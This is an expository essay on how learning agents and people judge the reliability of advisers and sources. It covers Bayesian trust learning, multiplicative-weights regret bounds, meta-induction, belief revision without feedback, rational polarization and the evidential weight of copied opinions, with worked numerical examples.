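*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes an agent that learns how reliable its adviser is while carrying out a task. The adviser suggests actions, such as which way to move. A number, λ, describes how strongly the adviser favours better actions. At λ = 0, its suggestions are random. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, it suggests the best one 67% of the time at λ = 1 and almost always at λ = 5. The agent assigns probabilities to five possible values of λ and updates them with Bayes' rule. Nobody tells the agent whether a suggestion was good, so it has to judge from what it observes during the task.

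In one test, the agent chased a moving target around a grid and averaged −10.7 points without advice. An agent that followed every suggestion averaged −3.3 with a good adviser (λ of 5) but −13.7 with a poor one (λ of 1), which was worse than having no advice. The learning agent averaged −2.8 with the good adviser and −8.0 with the poor one, the same as agents that knew the adviser's quality from the start. Even the poor adviser helped an agent that gave its suggestions the right weight.

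Asmar and Kochenderfer also made a version that assumed a 5% chance at each step that the adviser's quality had changed. This works much like discounting, because without new suggestions the agent's belief drifts back towards treating all five values as equally likely. When the adviser got worse, this version adjusted quickly, while the version that assumed a constant adviser did badly for longer. But it forgot useful things. In a test that allowed one suggestion per chase, a chase took about 32 steps, and by the end the agent had kept only about an eighth of what it had learned. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest a lower rate of change, or tying changes to identifiable events such as a new operator. The second idea would suit the newspaper that changes owners, because a reader could keep the full record until the sale and then discount it heavily.

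In these later tests the agent had to ask for advice, and asking took up a turn. When the adviser answered at random, the version that assumed constant quality soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per chase and a score of −11.28. The version that expected quality to change kept asking in case the adviser had improved, averaging 5.75 requests and a score of −12.64. An agent that wrongly assumed the adviser was good asked more than 21 times and averaged −15.01.

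In a different task, agents lost a point for each question they asked. The learning agents never asked, even when the adviser was excellent. They would have averaged about 10.2 points, like an agent without an adviser, while an agent that simply assumed the adviser was good averaged 11.8. Given their initial beliefs, the learning agents expected a single question to gain them less than the point they would lose, so they never found out that they were wrong about the adviser. An agent that loses points by requesting reports can therefore remain too distrustful indefinitely, however well it updates its beliefs.

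Too much trust can last as well. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It also sees the payoffs an expert gets, but not which options the expert chose. In each round it can learn either from its own result or from the expert's, and it picks whichever it expects to tell it more about the best option. With a perfect expert this can help enormously. In one set of simulated worlds, where the best option always paid the same amount, it reduced regret after 500 rounds by 99% compared with learning alone. (Regret here is the shortfall from always choosing the best option.)

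Jarne Ornia and colleagues then made the expert choose the best option only half the time and at random otherwise. There were 20 options and 500 possible worlds. Where the expert's payoffs could help identify the world, a learner that assumed the expert was perfect had persistently high regret. Another learner also estimated how the expert chose, found that the expert was unreliable, and went back to relying on its own experience.

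The trusting learner misread all its data in the same way, so more data didn't help. Suppose a newcomer to a town sees a colleague come back from lunch happy half the time and assumes that the colleague always eats at the best restaurant. The newcomer will conclude that even the best restaurant pleases people only half the time, and may settle for a mediocre place that does the same. Seeing the colleague return from more lunches only makes the newcomer more certain. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, a learner can still find the truth, though more slowly, if the expert's errors are rare enough, but a deliberately misleading expert can make it confident in a wrong answer. Their remedy assumes that the expert's habits stay the same and that the expert can't invent payoffs.

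Love and colleagues used the Beta formula in an agent called CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts). The agent faces 1,024 possible situations, each with eight possible actions, and experts sometimes recommend an action. It scores their advice against its own estimates of the actions' values, which improve with experience. When only one expert has advised on a situation, CLUE follows the advice with a probability equal to the expert's estimated reliability. If its confidence in the recommended action is below 25%, it ignores the advice.

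Love and colleagues ran CLUE in 100 random environments for 80,000 trials each. When its only expert was always right, CLUE learned faster than an agent without advice but more slowly than one that followed every suggestion. When the expert was always wrong, the agent that followed every suggestion never learned to act well, while CLUE did about as well as the agent without advice. CLUE learned faster with a panel of seven experts, ranging from always wrong to always right, than with the single expert that was always right.

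CLUE ranked the seven experts correctly, but its estimates were too close to the middle, with the perfect expert at 0.82 and the one that was always wrong at 0.11. Love and colleagues point out that the agent's own judgements are poor early on. Full counting gives these early judgements as much weight as later ones, which may explain much of the error. If so, discounting older judgements would help even though the experts never changed, because the agent got better at judging them.

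An agent can also learn which method of choosing whom to trust suits its environment. In *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions in Computational Trust*, Lygizou and Kalles (2024) simulated a market with 500 customers and 100 service providers, half of them harmful. Under one method, FIRE, customers choose providers from their own experience and other people's ratings. Under another, CA, customers announce a job, and each provider decides from its own past results whether it can do the job well. Lygizou and Kalles had earlier found that FIRE did better when providers came and went, and that CA did better when customers came and went. A new customer has no ratings of its own, but under CA the providers keep the records. But CA relies on bad providers turning down work.

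Lygizou and Kalles's adaptable customers took nine measurements of their surroundings, such as how many nearby providers were new, and learned from experience which of two methods to use. Across 18 experiments, they usually scored between customers who always used one method and those who always used the other, and never below the worse of the two. They beat both in two experiments where the customer and provider populations were both changing. Lygizou and Kalles think this was because conditions varied locally and each customer could pick the method that worked in its own neighbourhood. Learning which method to use can therefore improve results in a mixed environment, but it does worse than a fixed choice of the better method when that method is best throughout.

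### Why guarantees have to be relative

All these agents assume something about their environment, such as that an adviser's quality is constant or changes at a certain rate. Without any such assumption, an agent's accuracy can't be guaranteed. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains this with two sources, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". A deterministic policy always gives the same yes-or-no answer after the same history. Its first answer is therefore settled in advance, and the environment can be one where that answer is wrong. The history then settles its second answer, which can be wrong too, and so on. In such an environment the policy is wrong every time, while at least one of the two sources is right at least half the time.

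This environment is one of the possible sequences of outcomes, and every deterministic policy has a sequence like it. Such a sequence can occur without an adversary who predicts the agent's answers. An agent can avoid total failure by answering at random or stating probabilities, but if the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, no policy will be right more than half the time on average.

The agent can still hope to do nearly as well as its best source. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of that source. If the best of ten sources makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and the agent makes 230, its regret is 30. The agent doesn't know beforehand which source will be best, or whether even that source will be good. Even so, one method keeps regret low whatever the sources report and whatever the outcomes are.

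### Multiplicative weights

The method is called multiplicative weights, exponential weights or Hedge. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) gives a general version. With N sources and no reason to prefer any of them, it works as follows:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its report.
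3. When the truth comes out, give every source a loss between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no reports, this is 0 if the source was right and 1 if it was wrong.
4. Multiply each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate, and start the next round.

If the sources state probabilities, the agent can instead state their weighted average. Under the Brier score, this is never worse on average than picking a source at random. If one source says 1 and another says 0, with equal weights, picking one gives an expected score of 0.5, while stating the average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

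The learning rate determines how quickly the agent reduces the weight of a source that makes mistakes. With ten sources and 1,000 rounds, the rate that gives the best guarantee is about 0.136. Each mistake then reduces a source's weight by about 13%, so a source with ten more mistakes than another has about a quarter of its weight, and one with fifty more has about a thousandth.

The proof follows the total weight of all the sources. Let L be the agent's total expected loss after T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best source. That source's final weight is e^(−ηL*), so the total weight must be at least this large. The total starts at N. In a round where the agent expects a loss of ℓ, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the new total is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times the old one. After T rounds, then, the total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together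 and taking logarithms gives the form that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi:

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the agent takes too long to drop bad sources. A high rate makes the second term large, because the agent reacts too strongly to bad luck. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

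regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

With 10 sources and 1,000 rounds, the agent can expect to make at most about 34 more mistakes than the best source, or 3.4 per hundred rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit is 107, or about one per hundred. Adding sources raises the limit slowly. Even with 1,000 sources, it would be only 59 for 1,000 rounds. But the guarantee is weak when records are short, since with 10 sources it allows more than three extra mistakes in 10 rounds.

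*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) reports that this bound is the best possible when there are many sources and many rounds. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a version for an agent that doesn't know how many rounds there will be. The learning rate falls over time, and regret is at most √(T ln N), or about 48 in the same example.

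Some scoring rules allow better guarantees. One scores sources that state probabilities by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that with this loss, multiplicative weights with η = 1 is the same as Bayesian updating from equal priors. Total regret is then at most ln N, or about 2.3 for ten sources, no matter how many rounds there are. A related method keeps regret under the Brier score below a limit that also doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

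These guarantees compare the agent with the best single source over the whole period, which is a low standard if sources change. Suppose source A is right for 500 rounds and wrong for the next 500, while source B does the reverse. An agent using multiplicative weights soon follows A, whose lead grows so large that the agent keeps following it through nearly all of the second half. The agent makes about 500 mistakes but has almost no regret, because each source also makes 500. An agent that discounted old results by a factor of 0.9 per round would have switched to B about seven rounds into the second half. Some versions of multiplicative weights do nearly as well as the best sequence of sources, as long as switches are rare enough.

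The method also requires knowing how every source did, including those the agent didn't follow. This is easy with weather forecasts. But a patient who takes one doctor's advice usually doesn't learn how well another doctor's recommendation would have worked. In such cases the agent has to use some rounds to try sources it doesn't favour, and its regret is higher.

### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used these results to address David Hume's problem of induction. Induction is the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Hume argued that its past success can't justify it, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach tried to show instead that induction will succeed if any method will. His argument fails because a clairvoyant, for example, might correctly predict events that follow no regular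 pattern.

In *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), Schurz proposes applying induction to the methods of prediction. A "meta-inductivist" compares the track records of all available methods and gives more weight to the successful ones. If a clairvoyant keeps being right, the meta-inductivist will soon follow the clairvoyant. Schurz proves mathematically that this strategy will do about as well as the best available method in the long run, whatever the world is like. He then argues that since ordinary induction has had the best record so far, it is reasonable to keep using it.

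The result depends on how the meta-inductivist uses the records. Sterkenburg notes that copying the source with the best record so far often works well when the leading source seldom changes, but it can also fail completely. Suppose two sources always disagree, and the agent follows the one with more correct reports, or A if they are tied. In round one it follows A, and A is wrong. B is now ahead, so the agent follows B in round two, and B is wrong. The sources are tied again, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 rounds, each source has been right 500 times and the agent has never been right. If the agent used multiplicative weights instead, its expected number of mistakes would be at most 19 more than either source's. A source that wanted to deceive the agent could produce the same result by being accurate only until the agent started to follow it.

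Schurz's first weighting rule gave each method a weight equal to the amount by which it had outperformed the meta-inductivist. Its guarantee is weaker than that of multiplicative weights, allowing regret of up to 100 instead of 34 with ten methods and 1,000 rounds. Schurz also has a reservation about picking methods at random when the answer has to be yes or no, because the guarantee then holds only if events don't depend on the agent's random choices. That condition fails in some possible worlds, and the argument is meant to cover all of them.

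David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict the regret guarantee, which holds for each sequence of outcomes separately and so doesn't depend on how likely any of them is. If every possible sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is equally likely, the next outcome is always a fifty-fifty chance, and learning from records gains nothing. But treating all sequences as equally likely is a strong assumption, since it means that past outcomes carry no information about later ones. Schurz also points out in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that the theorems apply only to methods that are not clairvoyant.

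A more practical objection is that if every source is wrong 90% of the time, an agent that does about as well as the best of them is wrong about 90% of the time too. The agent can partly solve this by adding, for each source, an imaginary one that always reports the opposite. This doubles the pool from 10 to 20 but raises the limit on regret over 1,000 rounds only from 34 to 39. The agent can then benefit from an anti-reliable source without having to recognize it in advance. It can also add its own judgement to the pool. But if every source is random, reversing them doesn't help, and the agent has to find better ones.

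Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument achieves a lot but justifies less than it may seem to. It gives people a reason to follow the scientific method for now, because that method currently has the best record, but the reason would disappear if another method overtook it. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the guarantee also has to cover a growing pool of methods, since people can always come up with new ones. Ordinary agents have the same difficulty whenever a new source appears. Because the source has no record, the agent has to decide from its prior how much weight to give the first reports.

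## Judging a source by what one already believes

Agents often can't judge a source by its track record, because they never learn which of its reports were true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of witnesses in a criminal trial. Even when there is a track record, it depends on other evidence. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) points out that anyone who counts a pregnancy test's successes relies on later observations, which could in principle be mistaken too.

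An agent that can't observe outcomes has to fall back on expectation-based updating, as the volunteers studied by Collins and colleagues did. This is harder than keeping a record, because the agent has to use one report to revise both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source.

Suppose a homeowner tests old paint for lead with a cheap kit, and the result is positive. About one in ten houses of that age have lead paint. The homeowner never sends a sample to a laboratory.

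### Reliable or random

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model in which a source is either perfectly reliable or random. Few real sources answer at random, but Merdes and colleagues think the model is a reasonable minimum for an agent that doesn't know how an unreliable source produces its answers. The model can also represent partial reliability. A homeowner who thinks the kit is equally likely to be working or giving random results should expect it to be right 75% of the time.

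Let b be the agent's belief in the claim, r its trust (here, the probability that the source is reliable), and a the probability that a random source would assert the claim. If the paint contains lead, the kit may report lead because it works, with probability r, or by luck, with probability (1 − r)a. If the paint contains no lead, the kit can report it only by luck. Bayes' rule then gives

new belief = b(r + (1 − r)a) / (br + (1 − r)a)

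new trust = br / (br + (1 − r)a)

With b = 0.1, r = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the denominator of both formulas is 0.3. The homeowner's belief that there is lead rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and their trust in the kit falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. They should take the result seriously and also suspect the kit.

Trust falls whenever b is less than a, meaning that a guess is more likely than a working kit to produce the report. If a faulty kit showed "lead" only 10% of the time, the same result would leave trust at 0.5 and raise belief to 0.55. The agent therefore needs some idea of what an unreliable source would report. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive a more general version of this from axioms about rational choice. Their agent gives some weight to what it has been told about the accuracy of its information, and the rest to an alternative theory of where the information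 came from. Trust falls when the alternative explains the report better. For example, an email from a work acquaintance asking for money suggests a scam, because a real acquaintance is very unlikely to send one. Noor and Yang show that this kind of updating leads to a form of confirmation bias.

The agent has to revise its trust in the source and its belief in the claim from the same starting point. In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng describe a mistake they call pre-screening, in which people first use a report to revise their trust in an expert and then use the revised trust to weigh the same report. A homeowner who did this would count the surprising result against the kit twice. They would lower their trust in the kit to 0.17 and then raise their belief in lead only to 0.13, when it should be 0.25.

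### Anywhere from always wrong to always right

The kit might also be anti-reliable, perhaps because its colour chart is printed the wrong way round. Bovens and Hartmann's model leaves this out. The philosopher Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for it in a model called Laputa, which Olsson (2013) describes in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*. Trust in this model is a distribution over every reliability x from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). If τ(x) is the weight the agent gives to reliability x, and m is the mean of the distribution, then after the source asserts the claim

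new belief = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − m))

new τ(x) = τ(x) × (bx + (1 − b)(1 − x)) / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − m))

The belief formula is ordinary Bayesian updating with a source that is right with probability m. The trust formula shifts weight towards high reliabilities if the agent expected the report and towards low ones if it didn't.

Suppose the homeowner's trust in the kit starts as a Beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 1, which has a mean of 2/3. This is equivalent to having seen one correct result after starting with a flat prior. When the kit shows "lead", belief in lead rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Mean trust would rise to 3/4 if the result is correct and fall to 2/4 if it is wrong. The homeowner doesn't know which is true, so they average the two values, weighted by their new belief: 0.18 × 0.75 + 0.82 × 0.5, or about 0.55.

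The table shows the direction of each change. "Belief" means the side the agent already favours, and a trusted source is one with mean trust above 0.5.

| | Report the agent expected | Report that surprised the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | Belief strengthens, trust rises | Belief weakens, trust falls |
| Mean trust exactly 0.5 | Belief unchanged, trust rises | Belief unchanged, trust falls |
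| Distrusted source | Belief weakens, trust rises | Belief strengthens, trust falls |

In the bottom row, the agent reverses the source's reports, although its only basis for judging the source anti-reliable is its own beliefs.

### Does revising trust help?

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested this kind of updating in simulations. In each run, one source reported ten times on whether a claim was true. The researchers tried 21 reliabilities from 0 to 1 and 21 base rates (how often the claim was true), with 1,000 runs for each combination. The agent started undecided about the claim, with a mean trust of 2/3 in the source, and revised both its belief and its trust using Olsson's formulas. The researchers compared it with an agent whose trust stayed fixed at about 2/3 and with an optimal agent that knew the source's true reliability.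 Merdes and colleagues later added an agent that used Bovens and Hartmann's formulas.

The two agents that revised their trust were about as accurate as the one that didn't. Von Sydow and colleagues call the results "disastrous" and note that the Olsson agent did slightly worse than the fixed-trust agent when the source was right much more than half the time. In their own later simulation, agents that revised their trust without talking to others believed the truth slightly more strongly on average. But that average doesn't reflect how widely beliefs vary, which the Brier score penalizes.

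Fixed trust does well partly because an agent that misjudges a source's reliability will still reach the truth after enough reports, as long as its trust and the source's reliability are both above 0.5. It does badly with worse sources. After ten reports from a source whose reports are random, its expected Brier score is about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the source.

A short example shows why agents without outside knowledge never discovered a consistent liar. Suppose the claim is true and the source always says it is false. After the first report, the Olsson agent's belief that the claim is false rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The second report now fits what the agent believes, so its belief rises to 0.80 and its trust in the source to 0.70. After the third report, they are 0.90 and 0.75. An Olsson agent that starts out undecided about both the claim and the source does no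 better, because it never changes its mind about either.

A better formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose a source says "true" in 90% of its reports on one claim. The claim may be true and the source right 90% of the time, or the claim may be false and the source right 10% of the time. Any given series of reports is as likely in one case as in the other, so the agent can't tell which case it is in, however many reports it receives. Only its initial beliefs favour one over the other. Merdes and colleagues conclude that an agent using either model can't establish a source's reliability from its reports alone.

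Bovens and Hartmann avoid the problem by assuming that sources are never anti-reliable, so that a long run of identical reports shows that a source isn't guessing. Merdes and colleagues point out that this assumption may even make beliefs more accurate where liars are rare, because the agent won't mistake an honest source for a liar. But the agent needs to know from elsewhere that liars are rare. Agreement among several sources can sometimes replace feedback, provided the sources are not all wrong in the same way.

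### What the base rate adds

Background knowledge can help the agent tell a reliable source from an anti-reliable one. Suppose a source reports on many separate claims, and the agent knows that 90% of such claims are true. A source that is right 90% of the time will call 82% of them true. One that tosses a coin will call 50% true, and one that is wrong 90% of the time will call 18% true. The agent can then estimate the source's reliability without checking any of its answers. But if only half the claims are true, all three sources will call half of them true, and the agent can't tell them apart this way.

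In a second set of simulations, the researchers set the agents' initial belief to the true base rate. This made the Olsson agent's trust much more accurate when the base rate was close to 0 or 1. With anti-reliable sources, it did noticeably better than the fixed-trust agent, though it still made large errors with many of them. With very reliable sources and extreme base rates, it did worse than the fixed-trust agent, and worse than it had without knowing the base rate. Merdes and colleagues found that at these base rates the agents relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the source.

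For example, suppose 95% of claims of some kind are true, but this one is false, and a perfectly reliable source repeatedly denies it. After the first denial, the Olsson agent's belief that the claim is false rises from 5% to 9.5%, and its mean trust in the source falls from 0.67 to 0.52. After the second, its belief is 10.4% and its trust is 0.43. Because its trust is now below 0.5, it treats the third denial as evidence for the claim, and its belief that the claim is false drops to 8.1%. Later denials lower it further. The agent with trust fixed at 2/3 would think the claim probably false after five denials. Olsson describes a similar "vicious circle", in which someone whose own investigations always give the right answer comes to believe that they always give the wrong one.

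Knowing how common something is helps, on average, an agent judge sources, but it can also make the agent reject a good source in the rare cases where that source's report would be most useful.

### All together or one at a time

Part of the trouble comes from processing reports one at a time. In the simulations, the agents revised belief and trust after each report and carried only those two results forward to the next. This loses the connection between them. Once the kit has shown "lead", the homeowner knows that if the kit works, the paint must contain lead, but separate figures for belief and trust don't record this.

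Suppose the homeowner tests the paint five times and gets "lead" every time. Under Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, a kit that gives random results would do this only once in 32 tries. An agent that considers all five results together should end with a belief of 0.79 that there is lead and trust of 0.76 in the kit. An agent that processes them one by one ends with a belief of 0.41 and trust of 0.03, because it treats each result as a new surprise and lowers its trust in the kit each time.

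In Olsson's model, the error can also go the other way. Suppose an agent is undecided about a claim, has mean trust of 2/3 in a source, and hears from that source ten times that the claim is true. It should consider the reports together, which gives odds of 11 to 1. The fixed-trust agent reaches 1,024 to 1, and the agent that revises its trust after each report goes even higher. Both treat the ten reports as separate pieces of evidence, although a single fault in the source could explain them all. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) states more generally that reports from one source become dependent when its reliability is unknown. How much a new report should count therefore depends on what else the source has reported.

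Processing reports one at a time also makes their order matter. An Olsson agent that starts undecided and hears "true" three times and then "false" three times ends with 0.56 confidence in the claim. If the "false" reports come first, it ends at 0.44. An agent that considers all six reports together ends at 0.5 in either order, and so does an agent with fixed trust.

It would be better, then, to consider all of a source's reports together, but Merdes and colleagues doubt that real agents can, because they would have to foresee every report the source might make, or remember all its reports and recalculate from the beginning each time. This approach has another drawback in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where a source is either perfectly reliable or guessing. A perfectly reliable source never contradicts itself, so if the kit shows "lead" 99 times and "no lead" once, the homeowner has to conclude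 that it was guessing all along and return to their original belief.

Merdes and colleagues also rightly object that the agent's initial trust in the source never stops mattering. Suppose an agent starts undecided about a claim, with the same Beta distribution as before, and the source says "true" in 90% of its reports. The agent's belief approaches 0.9 and stays there even after a million reports, because the agent still can't rule out that the source is usually wrong.

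They go further and argue that an agent that considers all reports together isn't really learning how reliable the source is, because its conclusions depend only on its initial trust and the full set of reports. This seems too strong, because the same is true of an agent that counts a source's past successes, where order doesn't matter either. The homeowner whose trust in the kit rose to 0.76 after five matching results has also learned something they can use when testing another house.

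### How the same reports drive two people apart

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) gives the example of John and Mary, who hear the same source repeatedly assert a claim. Mary initially gives the claim a probability of 0.75, and John gives it 0.25. Both have a mean trust of 0.5 in the source, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first report doesn't change their beliefs about the claim, but it fits Mary's view and conflicts with John's, so her trust rises to 0.51 and his falls to 0.49. From then on, Mary treats each report as evidence for the claim and John as evidence against it. After 20 steps, Mary is almost certain that the claim is true, and John is almost certain that it is false.

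People who start out agreeing can come to disagree too. In Olsson's 2013 paper, two people both lean towards a claim but distrust each other, with a mean trust of 0.38. Each takes the other's arguments for the claim as evidence against it. One soon changes sides and argues that the claim is false. The other, still distrustful, takes those arguments as support for the claim. Each becomes more certain and trusts the other less, although both are sincere.

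Olsson concludes that "even ideally rational inquirers will predictably polarize or diverge under realistic conditions". Critics have objected that people who disagree with an equal should also lower their trust in their own investigations. Olsson replies that agents in the model split even when they do no investigating of their own, so lowering that trust wouldn't prevent the split. On this view, agents split because they judge sources by how well the reports fit their expectations and because they allow for sources that are systematically wrong. A single report can push people in opposite directions only if they make that allowance. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, which leaves out such sources, an assertion can never count against a claim.

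But this example doesn't show that ideally rational people would diverge, because John and Mary process the reports one at a time. Each initially thinks the source is as likely to be right 60% of the time as wrong 60% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Any series of reports is therefore as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If John and Mary considered all the reports together, Mary would stay at 0.75 and John at 0.25. Under Olsson's formulas, Mary would also become just as certain of the claim if the source kept denying it, because she would come to see the source as a liar. She is making a mistake if repeated assertions and repeated denials would both make her surer of the claim.

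### When divergence is rational

People who start with different views of the source have a better defence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she reasonably becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he reasonably becomes more confident that Jones is.

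Jern and colleagues prove when the same report can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two people agree on how likely the report is under each answer, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however different they were at first. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if something else also affects the report, such as the source's reliability, and they disagree about it.

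Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original view. In one of the explanations Jern and colleagues offer, readers think that most experts disagree with them and that experts who are wrong produce biased research. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. She also thinks that 90% of studies support the truth if the experts are right, but that studies are equally likely to support either side if the experts are wrong. Conflicting studies are then more likely if the experts are wrong, so reading them makes her more confident that the experts are wrong. To Alice, that probably means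 the death penalty does deter crime, so her belief that it does rises to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite views, goes from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the volunteers reasoned this way, only that the experiment doesn't rule it out. Divergence is also not the usual result. When the researchers chose probabilities at random for three kinds of problem that allow divergence, it occurred in about 5% to 12% of trials.

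People who update rationally can also diverge permanently. Suppose a source is either always right or always wrong. Mary thinks there is a 60% chance that a claim is true and a 60% chance that the source is always right, while John puts both at 40%. The source says the claim is true. So either the claim is true and the source is always right, or the claim is false and the source is always wrong. Mary's belief rises to 69% on both questions and John's falls to 31%. Further reports on the same claim will be identical, so they won't bring the two closer. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, proves that with two yes-or-no questions, evidence that links the answers in this way is essentially the only kind that can permanently drive people apart on both. Permanent divergence also requires that the evidence can never distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

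Even then, neither person can expect in advance to become more certain of their own side. Before the source speaks, Mary thinks there is a 52% chance that it will say "true", which would raise her belief to 69%, and a 48% chance that it will say "false", which would lower it to 50%. The average is 60%, which is where she started. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions require this, whatever people's background beliefs or levels of trust. If someone can predict that reading the news will make them more partisan, differences in trust can't justify the shift. Dorst thinks such predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if the standard assumptions are wrong.

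Another objection is that if John and Mary trust the same source differently, at least one of them must be wrong about it. Olsson replies that rationality requires only that a person's beliefs fit together, so a rational person can be badly mistaken. That may be a fair account of rationality, but it does little to help an agent that wants accurate beliefs.

Olsson also argues that polarization can benefit a group. Suppose a claim is true, and Mary's confidence in it starts at 0.75 and John's at 0.1. If Mary moves to 1 and John to 0, their average confidence in the truth rises from 0.425 to 0.5. But their average Brier score, where lower is better, worsens from 0.44 to 0.50, because John's score worsens by more than Mary's improves. Mary and John both assume that the source is either always right or always wrong. If that is so, and they could check one of its answers to another question, they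 would learn which it is and have no reason left to disagree.

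## Weighing several sources that may copy one another

Agreement among an agent's sources is stronger evidence if they found out separately than if they copied one another. Suppose the traveller who wants to know whether a museum opens on Mondays asks three people, each right 75% of the time, and all three say it does. Each answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three people found out separately, the ratios multiply, and prior odds of 1 to 1 become 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the second and third only repeated what the first told them, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, the same as after one answer.

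Copying matters just as much when sources disagree. If a fourth person, who is just as reliable and found out separately, says the museum is closed, a traveller who thinks all four are independent will put the odds that it opens at 9 to 1. If the second and third people copied the first, the correct odds are even.

### When agreement counts

Goldman works out exactly when a second opinion adds something. Suppose X asserts a claim and Y agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

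P(Y agrees | X asserts the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts the claim and it is false)

The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio that Y adds. A guru's blind follower agrees in both cases, so the ratio is 1. A follower who repeats only 80% of what X says, whether or not it is true, also adds nothing.

Two sources are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Such sources can still agree often, as two good thermometers do because both respond to the temperature. Full conditional independence lets us multiply the ratios, but a second opinion still adds some evidence when the sources are only partly independent. Suppose the traveller's second informant copies the first half the time and otherwise finds out separately. Given that the first said "open", the second will agree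 87.5% of the time if the museum opens and 62.5% of the time if it doesn't. The second answer therefore multiplies the odds by 1.4, bringing them to 4.2 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for two fully independent informants.

According to Goldman, Y can satisfy the condition in two ways. Y may reach the conclusion without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does, or Y may listen to X's reasons, look for flaws and agree only after finding none. A small group of independent sources can therefore outweigh a large group that copies. On a yes-or-no question, agreement among three independent experts who are each right 75% of the time multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by 27, while agreement among ten equally reliable experts who all repeat one leader multiplies them by only 3.

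A novice often can't tell how independent the experts are. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman replied that experts in one field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. Goldman seems right, and wrongly assuming independence would be a serious mistake, because the agent would triple its odds with every copy.

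In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who defended believing people by default) rejects Goldman's principle that a non-independent opinion adds nothing. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that no notion of dependence makes the principle true for people who are equally well placed to judge.

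In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument with a story about a logic exam. A student who wants to cheat sees that Anna has given one answer and Beth and Chad the opposite one. All three are good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement adds support if he checked Beth's answer or first made sure that she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but then he was behaving irrationally and wasn't really the equal of the other two.

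Copying can be informative. Suppose Beth is equally likely to be a good logician, who is right 90% of the time, or someone who guesses. Her answer then has a 70% chance of being right. Chad doesn't look at the problem, but he knows Beth fairly well. He would copy her 90% of the time if she were good and 30% of the time if she were guessing. If he copies her, the chance that she is good rises to 75%, and the chance that her answer is right rises to 80%.

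This example supports Lackey, but it also satisfies Goldman's condition, because Chad would copy 69% of Beth's right answers and only 40% of her wrong ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call someone like Chad dependent, which an agent that uses the likelihood ratio doesn't need to decide.

Barnett defends the principle with another example, in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and their agreement is no more evidence than one person's report. Barnett proposes that agreement adds nothing when it could have been predicted with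 certainty. That is correct but doesn't cover every case, because a follower who tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat the guru or stay silent also adds nothing, even though nobody could have predicted whether he would agree.

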